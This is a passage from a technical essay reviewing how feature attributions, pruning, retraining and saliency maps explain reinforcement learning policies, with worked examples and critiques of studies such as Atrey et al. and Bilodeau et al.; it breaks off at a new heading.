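An input with a positive global score can still do harm in some situations. In one small grid world, an agent observes its x and y coordinates and has to reach a goal. Globally, x contributes 1.43 to the return and y contributes 0.64. Yet in one square, y's contribution is negative, because an agent that knows only y is more likely to turn the wrong way than one that knows nothing.

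Measuring reward is also difficult in practice, because a short test is most likely to miss the inputs whose failure is rare but disastrous. If we test the cart for 100 steps with its obstacle sensor stuck at "clear", there is a 37% chance that no obstacle appears while the cart has an order to go. The test would then show no loss of reward.

All of these calculations also assume that we know the controller's objective. Inverse optimal control instead infers the objective from the controller's behaviour. Porcari, Materassi and Formentin (2025), in *eXplainable AI for data driven control*, use it as a local explanation of one trajectory. They approximate the system near that trajectory with a linear model, then find the cost function that a controller would have to minimise to behave the same way. The result is a set of priorities among errors and control effort instead of a ranking of inputs.

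These priorities can differ from the ones the designer chose. Porcari and colleagues built a controller with a weight of 0.3 on errors in one quantity and 0.1 on errors in another. The recovered weights were 0.265 and 0.112 when the controller planned ten steps ahead, but 0.014 and 0.041 when it planned five. When planning five steps ahead, it therefore behaved as if the second error mattered more than the first, and as if both mattered much less compared with effort.

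### Cutting an input out of a trained policy

Pruning an input to a neural network means setting all the weights that lead out of it to zero. This has exactly the same effect as fixing the input at zero and leaving the network unchanged. The network then behaves as if the sensor were stuck at whatever value zero represents in the designer's encoding.

If the cart's code uses 0 for "clear" on the obstacle sensor and 0 for "wait" in the order, pruning gives the sensor a score of 10 and the order a score of 0.49. If the designer had instead coded the sensor as "path clear", with 1 for yes and 0 for no, pruning would leave it stuck at "near", and its score would fall to 0.49. The cart behaves the same under both codes, so pruning scores are hard to interpret unless we know what zero means for each input.

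Gross applied pruning to the sepsis policy using COOL-MC, a tool that connects a trained policy to a model checker. A model checker is software that calculates exact probabilities in a mathematical model instead of estimating them from test runs. COOL-MC starts at the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. This produces a model of every state the policy can reach, with a probability for every transition. After an input is pruned, COOL-MC checks the policy again, and the input's score is the change in the probability of survival.

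With all 47 inputs, the policy achieves a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in this model. The worst possible policy would achieve 0.633, so no input can score more than 0.242, however much the policy depends on it.

The previous fluid dose had by far the largest pruning score, which is consistent with Gross's permutation result that it ranked first in 93.4% of states. COOL-MC can also label each state with its top-ranked input and calculate how likely a patient is to reach a state with a given label. For the previous fluid dose, this probability was 1.0, which adds little to the 93.4% because a patient needs to pass through only one such state to count.

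Gross's conclusion that the policy relies "almost entirely" on previous dosing is stronger than the evidence supports. An input that ranks first matters more than any other single input, but the other 46 could still matter a lot together. The policy is also less likely to simply repeat the last dose because it was first trained to copy an optimal policy, and a safety mechanism then replaced any suboptimal action during further training.

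Alternatively, the network may use the previous dose as a label for the patient's state. Each state in the model is the average of a cluster of similar records, so an exact dose might be enough to identify many of the states. The network could then have learned which treatment goes with which dose. This is speculation, but such a policy would also do perfectly in the model and could fail on new patients, so Gross's concern about generalisation is reasonable under either explanation.

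Checking a model of the environment has two advantages over testing the policy on recorded data. The calculation includes rare events at their exact probabilities, whereas a short test of the cart might miss them. It also accounts for the consequences of each changed action. For example, a patient who gets a different dose moves on to different states, where the pruned policy may make further mistakes. Counting changed actions in a fixed set of states leaves out these consequences.

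However, the results are exact only for the model. Researchers built it from about 17,000 patient records of treatment between 2001 and 2012, and they reduced the patients' conditions to 716 clusters. The benchmark's creators warn against using it to guide medical practice. COOL-MC also requires a discrete set of actions and a policy without memory, and it cannot yet handle very large models.

Pruning can also show how importance changes during a task. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied a simulated taxi that was certain to complete two jobs. They ranked its inputs by how strongly each input's activity correlated with that of the rest of the network, and made separate rankings from the set of states for completing one job and the set for completing two.

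For two jobs, the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs ranked highest. Pruning these inputs reduced the chance of completing both jobs to 0.25, which is what the taxi would achieve by guessing among the four possible destinations. For one job, the top inputs were the fuel level, one coordinate of the destination and the number of completed jobs. Pruning them reduced the chance of success to zero. The first passenger always starts in the same place, so the taxi doesn't need to observe a passenger's location until the second job.

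Gross and Spieker call this kind of explanation "semi-global" because it covers a region of the environment instead of one state or the whole policy. But their pruning test is fairly weak evidence for the rankings. They pruned the top inputs together, so the taxi might need only one of them, and they didn't report what happens when low-ranked inputs are pruned.

### Retraining without an input

Pruning an input from a trained policy may make the input look more necessary than it is, because the policy has had no chance to adapt to its absence. Retraining without the input allows a new policy to adapt.

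If we trained a new cart without the obstacle sensor, it would learn never to drive. Driving on every order would earn an average of 0.98 per ordered step but cost 20 in collisions. The new cart would earn nothing, a loss of 0.49 compared with the original. A new cart trained without the order would drive whenever the path is clear, and it would lose nothing, because the reward contains no penalty for driving without an order. The four measures now give:

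| Measure | Obstacle sensor | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.0196 | 0.49 |
| Share of actions changed by permutation | 0.0196 | 0.49 |
| Reward lost per step when the input is cut (stuck at "clear" or "wait") | 10 | 0.49 |
| Reward lost per step after retraining | 0.49 | 0 |

The order determines almost half of the original cart's actions, but the task doesn't require it. In practice, the zero in the last row would probably mean that the designer forgot to penalise unordered driving. The result of retraining also depends on which other inputs are available. With the warning lamp added, a cart retrained without the obstacle sensor could learn to use the lamp and would lose nothing, but the original cart would still crash if its obstacle sensor got stuck at "clear".

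Yu and colleagues tested their ranking by training new policies on only the key types of input for each skill. For recovering from a fall, these were joint positions and the direction of gravity. Trotting policies also used linear velocity, and bounding policies used all four key types. Policies for both gaits kept the clock signal. The new policies reached 94.7% of the full-input policies' performance for recovery, 99.1% for trotting and 93.7% for bounding, averaged over five measures that included posture and energy use.

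Policies trained on the five low-ranked types did much worse at the two gaits, reaching only 11.7% of the full policies' forward speed in trotting and 5.9% in bounding. Their heading accuracy was 57.3% of the full policies' in both gaits, but a robot that moves in random directions scores about 50% on this measure.

The cart's obstacle sensor shows that an input can seem unimportant on ordinary steps and still be vital in an emergency. Yu and colleagues partly tested for this by throwing a 10 kg box at the simulated robot and making it cross loose rubble. The policies with only key inputs still achieved 96% to 101% of the full policies' performance.

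The main comparison has a confound. The full policies began each training episode in a random pose, whereas the key-input policies began in poses that Yu and colleagues had designed for each skill to make learning more efficient. These poses may account for some of the key-input policies' success. The supplement includes learning curves for key inputs with random poses, which help to separate the two effects during training. But the figures of 94.7%, 99.1% and 93.7% all come from policies that had both the key inputs and the designed poses.

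Policies trained on the low-ranked inputs performed poorly, except at recovering from a fall. The recovery policy that Yu and colleagues selected from those trained on these inputs performed about as well as the others, but training produced a successful policy much less often. For this skill, the key inputs seem to make learning more reliable without being strictly necessary for the finished movement. This may be because the low-ranked inputs include foot positions, which the robot calculates from its joint positions and which therefore carry much of the same information.

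Even without the confound, these results would be evidence about the task, not about the original policy. A robot that trots well with three types of sensor shows that trotting doesn't require the other six. The original network may still have used all nine, and its robot might fall over if one of the six broke. Testing this would require permuting or removing the original network's inputs.

A more recent study, *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (Saleem, Raza and Williams, 2026), makes it possible to compare average local scores with retraining for the same input. Its agents learn to edit a record, such as a credit application, one feature at a time until a classifier's prediction changes. They observe the record's features and the classifier's current prediction. Saleem and colleagues averaged SHAP scores over a sample of visited states, and the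 prediction ranked first on five of seven datasets and in the top three on the other two. With LIME, it ranked first on four datasets but fell outside the top five on two others.

They also trained agents that couldn't observe the prediction. These agents changed the classifier's prediction less often, but only by 1 to 8 percentage points. On a dataset about forest cover, the prediction led the SHAP ranking by a wide margin, yet agents without it succeeded 99% of the time instead of 100%. These results are consistent because the classifier calculates its prediction from the same features that the agent observes. An agent can therefore learn to work out much of the prediction, but it has little reason to if it can already see it.

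## Does a saliency map show what an agent is responding to?

Each input ranked so far had a fixed meaning, such as a joint angle or a dose of fluid. Many agents observe images instead, and a pixel has no fixed meaning. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, a pixel can show the ball in one frame and the background in the next. We therefore learn little from a pixel's average importance over a whole game. Researchers usually draw a separate saliency map for each frame and look for patterns as the game goes on.

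### Four kinds of map

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, sort the maps used on game-playing agents into four kinds:

- *Jacobian maps* plot the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to each pixel.
- *Perturbation maps* plot how much the outputs change when a small patch is blurred.
- *Object maps* plot how much the network's estimate of the return changes when the background colour covers a whole object, such as an enemy.
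- *Attention maps* come from networks with a built-in component that gives each region of the image a weight. The weights themselves form the map.

Saliency maps made from attention weights need no extra experiment, because the policy already computes those weights when it chooses an action. But a large weight only means that the network passed on information from a region of the input, and later layers may ignore that information.

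The blur method comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They found Jacobian maps hard to interpret, and they avoided covering patches with grey squares because a square adds edges and a colour that weren't there before. For each point on the screen, they mix the frame I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M.

The mask M is strongest at the chosen point and fades with distance. The point's score is

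½ Σ (zₐ(I) − zₐ(I′))², summed over all actions a,

where zₐ is the raw number that the network gives action a before converting these numbers into probabilities. They repeat this at every fifth pixel and fill in the gaps. A second map does the same for the network's estimate of the return.

Blurring a uniform area changes nothing, so an empty part of the screen scores close to zero even if the agent relies on it being empty. The score also counts changes that have no effect on the action. If a blur adds 1 to each of an agent's six raw numbers, the action probabilities stay the same, but the score is 3.

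### Frames the game could never draw

An Atari game stores its state, such as the positions of the ball and the remaining bricks, and draws every frame from it. A blur changes the pixels after the game has drawn them. No state of Breakout produces a blurred ball, so blurring shares the drawback of marginal averaging in that it tests the network on inputs unlike any it was trained on.

Blur maps are even harder to interpret when an agent has memory. Greydanus and colleagues' agents retain information from earlier frames, but the method blurs only the current one. In Pong, the maps highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise winning sequence against a predictable opponent. However, the ball may have scored low only because the agent could work out its position from the several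 sharp frames that came before the blurred one.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change to an image. A *distortion*, such as a blur, changes the pixels but not the game's state. A *semantics-preserving* change alters the state but keeps the concept under study intact, as mirroring the scene does. A *fat-hand* change alters the concept as well, for example by moving the player somewhere else. Claims about agents usually concern concepts such as tunnels and enemies, and semantics-preserving changes are the most direct way to test those claims.

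### From a bright patch to an explanation

To find out how researchers use saliency maps, Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three claims came with further evidence.

Some explanations would be hard to test. One paper explained that an agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, shot at a diver because it had mistaken the diver for an enemy. It is unclear what experiment could prove this wrong.

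Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every such claim in the same form:

objects X are salient ⟹ the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B.

A popular claim about Breakout is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and knocks out many bricks. In this form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves to send the ball towards it. Moving the tunnel would test this claim.

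Atrey and colleagues did this with ToyBox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers set the state directly. After each change, the game redrew the frame, and they measured the average saliency in a box around each object, using Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency maps.

### Three claims under test

To test whether a Breakout agent had learned to identify tunnels, Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. They reasoned that if it had, the tunnel should stay about equally salient wherever it was. Instead, the tunnel's saliency fell when the bricks moved left and rose when they moved right. The paddle was on the right in that frame, so Atrey and colleagues also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern still did not return.

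This is good evidence that the agent doesn't recognise tunnels wherever they appear, though it might still recognise them where it usually digs. The test is also indirect, because it measured how salient the tunnel was, not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues hypothesized that the agent uses the score to guide its route. They changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded reward and saliency over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 runs. The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, and how much less depended on how the score was changed. The score's saliency over time, however, changed little.

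They then calculated how strongly the differences in reward correlated with the differences in saliency:

| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Jacobian maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| reset to 0 every 5–20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
| random number every 5–20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

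Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Atrey and colleagues write that the object-map correlations, which range from 0.041 to 0.274, were statistically insignificant in all but one case. Their own table of p-values shows the opposite, with only the 0.041 correlation insignificant. But the p-values seem to be calculated as if 1,000 consecutive steps were independent observations, which makes weak correlations look more certain than they are.

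Changing the score harmed the agent's play, so the maps correctly showed that the agent depends on it. But they could not show how the agent uses the score, or which changes to it would harm its play most.

In Amidar, enemies near the player looked more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. The object saliency maps from 1,000 frames of ordinary play gave little support for this. One enemy's saliency fell with distance (a correlation of −0.275), while another's rose slightly (0.119). When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or further away, no enemy's correlation differed significantly from zero.

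They report no correlation for the blur maps either, but in ordinary play the correlation between salience and distance was between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, so closer enemies were somewhat more salient. When the researchers set the distance themselves, only one enemy still had a significant correlation, and it was weaker (−0.126). Something else that varies with distance, such as the player's position in the maze, may have caused the original pattern. The samples with moved enemies were smaller, though, so the researchers could have missed a weak effect.

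Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one, and that only an experiment can support a hypothesis a map suggests. This advice is reasonable based on the survey alone. The three cases are narrower evidence, since they cover two games and one network architecture. The agents also had no memory, unlike Greydanus and colleagues' agents, and Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that repeated interventions would work poorly on agents with memory.

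A more basic limit is the assumption that saliency should stay the same if the agent has learned the concept. The warehouse cart violates this assumption because its rule never changes, yet the size of a nearby obstacle's score depends on whether the cart has an order to go. Similarly, an agent could recognise every tunnel but respond to one only when the ball can reach it.

A failed hypothesis also has two possible causes: the map may be faulty, or the person looking at it may have misread it (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022, *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*).

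### Scrambling the network

One way to test the map without an observer is to destroy what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map each time. If the map barely changes, it can't be explaining anything the network learned. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the training images, and compared the maps with those of properly trained networks.

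Plain gradients passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces sharper maps. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. They also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score was still similar. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost immediately. The image can dominate the map because the method multiplies the gradients by each pixel's distance from the baseline. Yu and colleagues also used absolute integrated gradients to rank the four-legged robot's sensors, so that ranking would be worth repeating with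 a scrambled policy.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of these failures come from the images. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, even an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit. A correct map of the trained network should also be bright there, so similar maps for the two networks are not evidence against the method.

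Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right answer. On this task, guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both halves for untrained ones. It therefore passed the test, which checks whether maps differ between trained and untrained networks, as did plain gradients. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

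Sarpong and Commey also call the test necessary but not sufficient. Random noise generated from the network's weights would explain nothing, but it would pass the test because new weights would give new noise.

Researchers still use the test, though more cautiously. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) criticizes scrambling from the output down, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites such shortcomings and treats the test as only a complementary check. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops one of the original measures of similarity between maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a version that averages over noisy copies of each input to make the results more stable.

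### The same tests on agents

Huber and colleagues applied the scrambling test to deep Q-network (DQN) agents in four Atari games. A DQN estimates the return from each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. The researchers drew five kinds of perturbation map for 1,000 frames of each game.

Most of the maps changed substantially as the network was scrambled. But Greydanus and colleagues' blur maps hardly depended on the output layer, which most directly influences the choice of action. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, made the maps depend on that layer much more. This fits the weakness in the formula above, which counts changes in the outputs whether or not they affect the choice.

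Huber and colleagues also tested whether the brightest pixels in a saliency map were the ones that mattered most. They replaced every pixel in a frame, then restored about 1.2% of them at a time, starting with those brightest in the map. If the map is accurate, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. They ran the test with both black and random replacement pixels, and measured both the estimated return and the advantage, which is how much the action's value exceeds the state's overall value.

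Huber and colleagues found no method that did well on all four versions of the test. When the test used random pixels and measured the advantage, maps of noise scored higher than every real method in two games, with 0.40 against 0.38 in Frostbite and 0.89 against 0.87 in Space Invaders. These gaps are tiny compared with the variation between frames, which suggests the real maps did no better than noise. Drawing some of the maps with a different replacement raised the best results to 0.73 and 1.04, but those maps then did about as badly as noise when the test used black pixels. Each map seems to measure sensitivity to one kind of damage, which may not carry over to another.

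The best method also depended on the output being tested. SARFA, which looks for effects specific to the chosen action, did best in all but one game when the test used the advantage and black pixels. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined highlighted the on-screen score, whereas maps from every other method regularly did. The score is a good indication of how well a game is going, so this difference fits Beechey and colleagues' warning that what matters to an estimate of the return may not explain the agent's actions.

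Saliency maps are still difficult to evaluate. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists the same choices as affecting the results of tests that alter the image: patch size, what replaces the patches, and which output is measured.

Nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a trained network looks like. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) have started to address this underlying problem in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* by rebuilding the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it. They know exactly how the console works, so they can check whether a saliency map of it is correct.

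In Space Invaders, the joystick moves a cannon, but the ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is zero everywhere because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, which an infinitesimal change in the joystick doesn't alter. A naive saliency map would therefore show no effect of the joystick on the screen. When Maier and colleagues smoothed the position slightly, the map highlighted exactly the edges of the cannon that move. So far they have tested gradients only on the console. They describe the project as a foundation for a benchmark, and have yet to rank saliency methods or extend the approach to trained agents.

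### Finding hypotheses and catching gross errors

Researchers can also test saliency maps by adding a cue to the input that they expect the agent to rely on. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert player and added a few pixels at the top of each frame. These pixels encoded the expert's most probable action for one group of agents and were random for a control group. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed the difference clearly in all three games, and a small survey suggested that they helped students see it too. The test was easy because a few pixels encoded the action to copy, but real agents can also take shortcuts of this kind.

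Maps can also suggest where to look for a fault. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of some weak agents did not highlight the ghosts that the player has to avoid. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the rewards, and they found a likely reason: the agents received no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

One of the three tested claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey followed the same pattern. Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames that a Seaquest agent would rate highly for each action. They noticed that in many of these frames, whatever the action, the submarine was low on oxygen, when the only sensible action is to surface. They then ran the agent and found that it died mainly from running out of oxygen, not from collisions.

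*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for saliency maps of agents. The study added up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of frames, rather than interpreting single maps by eye, and compared agents trained with four algorithms, ten agents for each. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency for agents trained with DQN or the related QR-DQN, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C or PPO.

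Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. Most of the agents played about as well as before, but the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, a weakness that their normal scores would not have revealed. Changing the wall or the score display, which had received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any agent.

Bricks cover more of the screen than the ball does, so they may receive more saliency whatever the agent is doing. This can't explain a difference between agents, though, because the same frames were used for all of them. The uneven reliance on bricks also appeared with three other saliency methods. But the experiment mainly compares two pairs of algorithms, which differ in many ways besides saliency, so it doesn't show that a given share of saliency predicts a given loss of reward.

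Another experiment by Beylier and colleagues is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press coloured buttons, and most of the saliency was on readings from the arm itself instead of on vision. They suspected that the agents had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved. The new agents' maps showed more saliency on the buttons, but these agents also performed far worse, with an average score of −4.5 instead of 76.4. Moving the buttons for the original agents would have been a more direct test.

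Adding up saliency by object also requires someone to decide in advance what the objects are. Beylier and colleagues note that this can hide relations such as distances and speeds. A Breakout agent might respond mainly to the gap between the ball and the paddle, but its map would show only that both objects matter.

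## Can an attribution tell what the policy would do if an observation changed?

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that using attribution scores to infer how a policy would respond to a changed observation can be no better than guessing when the scores come from a complete and linear method, such as integrated gradients or Shapley values. For example, even if speed has a large positive score for braking, the policy may not brake harder at a higher speed. Beylier and colleagues learned how Breakout agents would react to recoloured bricks by recolouring the bricks and letting the agents play.

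### Two steering rules with the same score

Suppose a cart drives along a lane and measures how far it has drifted from the middle. The reading z runs from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). The policy outputs a steering command, and positive commands steer right. Here are two possible rules:

f(z) = z

g(z) = −z − 1.633 × max(0, z − 0.3)

Rule f steers right when the cart has drifted right, which makes the drift worse. Rule g steers back towards the middle, and steers more sharply once the cart is more than 0.3 to the right.

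Suppose the drift is 0.1 and the baseline is a set of readings spread evenly from −1 to 1. Because there is only one input, a complete method must give it a score equal to the command at 0.1 minus the average command over the baseline.

| Rule | Command at 0.1 | Average command | Score | Command at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.1 | 0 | **0.1** | 0.2 |
| g | −0.1 | −0.2 | **0.1** | −0.2 |

The average for g comes entirely from its second term, because −z averages to zero. The quantity max(0, z − 0.3) averages 0.1225 over the range, and multiplying by 1.633 gives 0.2.

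Both scores are correct, since each rule's command at 0.1 is 0.1 above its own average. But if the drift grows to 0.2, one command rises and the other falls. g falls over the whole range, so its positive score doesn't reflect a general tendency to steer right as the cart drifts right.

This difference determines whether a controller can correct an error. Suppose that at each step the cart moves sideways by half the command's value. From an initial drift of 0.1, rule f takes the cart to 0.76 in five steps, while rule g brings it back to 0.003. An engineer who knows only the score cannot tell which rule is installed.

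Knowing the current command as well doesn't solve the problem. Adding 0.2 to g raises its command and its average equally, so its score stays at 0.1 and its command becomes 0.1, the same as f's. The score also can't show whether the policy responds to small changes at all. The rule −0.816 × max(0, z − 0.3) gives a command of 0 for every drift below 0.3, and it also scores 0.1.

### From the example to the theorem

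Bilodeau and colleagues treat the inference as a hypothesis test. The hypothesis might be that the command rises when z rises slightly. A test takes the scores and answers yes or no, possibly with some randomness. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a "yes" among all policies for which yes is right, and its specificity is the lowest probability of a "no" among all policies for which no is right. Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The theorem is that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can beat this:

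sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

The two steering rules illustrate the main idea of the proof. They have the same score, so any test that uses only the score, however it interprets it, must return yes with the same probability p for both. The test is then right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p.

With many inputs, the proof uses policies that are sums of one-variable functions, each made of straight pieces. Linearity lets us handle the terms one at a time. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that if a method is complete and gives zero to inputs with no effect, the only possible score for a function of one input is its current value minus its baseline value. We can choose any behaviour near the current reading, then bend the function further away until its average produces the score we want. Doing this for every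 term changes the policy's local behaviour completely without changing any score, and it doesn't require the inputs to interact.

The theorem requires the class of possible policies to be rich enough to contain these bent functions, and neural networks easily meet that requirement. A network can compute rule g with only three hidden units of the common type that outputs max(0, ·), since −z = max(0, −z) − max(0, z).

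The bend also has to lie within the range of the baseline. If the baseline readings ran only from −0.2 to 0.2, both rules would be straight over that range, and their scores would be 0.1 and −0.1, which have the correct signs. But to rely on this, we would have to know in advance how far the policy stays straight.

### What the theorem does not rule out

For a linear policy, an attribution can show how the command would change with the reading. If the command is a constant plus a slope times z, the score is the slope times the current reading's difference from the average, so dividing by that difference gives the slope. The score's sign alone can still mislead, since at a drift of −0.1, rule f scores −0.1 even though its slope is +1.

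Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend this to smooth models that are nearly linear. For any complete and linear method that ignores irrelevant inputs, the scores are close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline. Under a further continuity condition, the error is at most proportional to the model's greatest curvature anywhere in the input range. Rule g is straight around 0.1, but a bend at 0.3 causes its misleading score.

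The result also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient is +1 for f and −1 for g, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer for small enough changes. How small depends on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope is s > 0 at the current reading and can change by at most β per unit of z, the command stays above its current value for any increase smaller than 2s/β. With a slope of 1 and β = 4, this holds for increases smaller than 0.5. Without a limit on β, the gradient guarantees nothing for a change of any stated size.

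The averaging that lets integrated gradients handle saturated inputs also loses the slope at the current observation, which we need to predict the effect of a small change.

### Are ordinary policies this misleading?

The theorem is about the worst case, so one could reasonably object that training rarely produces a policy like g. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this in two ways. First, they calculate that for a simple family of polynomials, the sign of the attribution can be misleading about the model's local behaviour.

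A similar calculation for the steering cart shows how often this can happen. Suppose the rule is az + bz², with a and b drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, and keep the even baseline from −1 to 1. The score is then az + b(z² − ⅓), while the slope is a + 2bz. The score and slope have opposite signs for 30% of the rules at a drift of 0.5 and for 47% at 0.1, where guessing would be wrong for 50%. The score is least reliable near the middle of the lane because the linear term contributes little to it there.

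They also ran experiments, training neural networks on several datasets and checking how well attributions revealed the networks' behaviour. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing, with some exceptions. Nobody designed these networks to be misleading, so the problem isn't confined to artificial counterexamples. The exceptions show that the scores can carry some information about trained networks. This may happen when a network is close to linear over the range that the baseline covers.

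More recently, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also found mixed results when it compared attribution scores with direct interventions on features inside a language model. Most associations between the scores and the measured effects did not survive statistical correction. Attribution methods that agreed with each other did not agree better with the interventions. Individual scores retained some information about the direction of an effect, but averaging them destroyed it.

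### What else would one have to know?

The impossibility depends on how many policies remain possible before anyone looks at the score. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define an informative explanation. Suppose a user knows what class of functions the model belongs to and sees its output for one input. The explanation is informative if it then rules out some previously possible pattern of outputs on a random sample of other inputs.

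They apply this test to several kinds of explanation, including the counterfactual, an alternative input that would change the model's decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope | functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| Shapley values with marginal averaging | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
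| Any counterfactual | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | – | decision trees of any depth, continuous functions |

Limited depth helps because a tree with K levels of questions has at most 2ᴷ different outputs. If matching a sample requires all of them, the tree can't also be adjusted to produce an arbitrary score. A deep tree can be, because it is always possible to add tiny branches between the sampled points.

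If a counterfactual is the nearest one, every closer input gets the same decision, so we know what the policy would do if an observation changed by less than that distance. Most software can't guarantee this, because it searches for a nearby counterfactual without ensuring that it is the nearest.

Günther and colleagues also prove that Shapley values are uninformative for sums of one-variable trees of any depth, even though the scores for these sums are perfectly accurate. Each score equals the height of its input's curve at the current value, measured from the curve's average, but the height at one point doesn't determine where the curve goes next. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose an alternative framework that gives up completeness, but that isn't enough by itself to solve the problem. In their two-input example, an input's score is the model's output at that input's current value, averaged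 over the other input, so it is still the height of a curve at one point.

Collecting many scores might fix this. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) explains single decisions of a controller for industrial compressed air and also plots SHAP values against the raw value of each input. Such a plot would distinguish the two steering rules, because between drifts of 0.1 and 0.2 the score rises from 0.1 to 0.2 under f and falls from 0.1 to 0 under g.

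The plot works here because, with one input and a fixed baseline, the difference between two scores equals the difference between two commands, which we could have found by running the policy twice. Günther and colleagues prove that for the complex function classes they study, any finite number of explanations is uninformative, since a function can still take any values between the points examined.

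Günther and colleagues set a demanding standard, because they count only what an explanation rules out with certainty. A score could make one policy much more likely than another and still be uninformative by this standard. The researchers leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work, and they explicitly reject the conclusion that local explanations are "wrong or useless". They consider such explanations reasonable for debugging and exploring data, where a misleading hint does little harm. Even an explanation that meets the standard may contain too little information to be useful in practice.

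### When a score of zero is safe to act on

Attributions can partly tell engineers whether an input is safe to drop. Engineers often drop inputs whose average absolute SHAP value is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can go wrong even when the average is exactly zero. In its example, the data lie on a ring, and one feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring although the model's output clearly depends on that feature.

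Two sensors are enough to see how scores can hide a dependence. Suppose sensors A and B always agree in practice, and both are on half the time. A policy brakes with these probabilities:

| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| **A off** | 0 | 1 |
| **A on** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Switching A on raises the probability of braking by 0.5 if B is off and lowers it by 0.5 if B is on. With marginal averaging, these effects cancel, so A scores zero in both situations that occur. But if A fails and reads "off" while B is on, the policy goes from braking half the time to braking every time. More generally, *Null importance* (2026) explains that nullity guarantees a score of zero for an irrelevant input, but contributions that cancel can also produce a zero.

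Shuffling each sensor's readings independently before choosing the situations to explain solves this problem, because the shuffled data includes the mismatched cases, where A's score is no longer zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a small average score over the shuffled data does justify dropping the input, even when the scores come from the popular approximation KernelSHAP. Their guarantee covers whether an input matters at all, but not which way the policy would move if the input changed.

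*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name to the theorem above but proves something separate, about rankings of correlated inputs.

### Asking the policy directly

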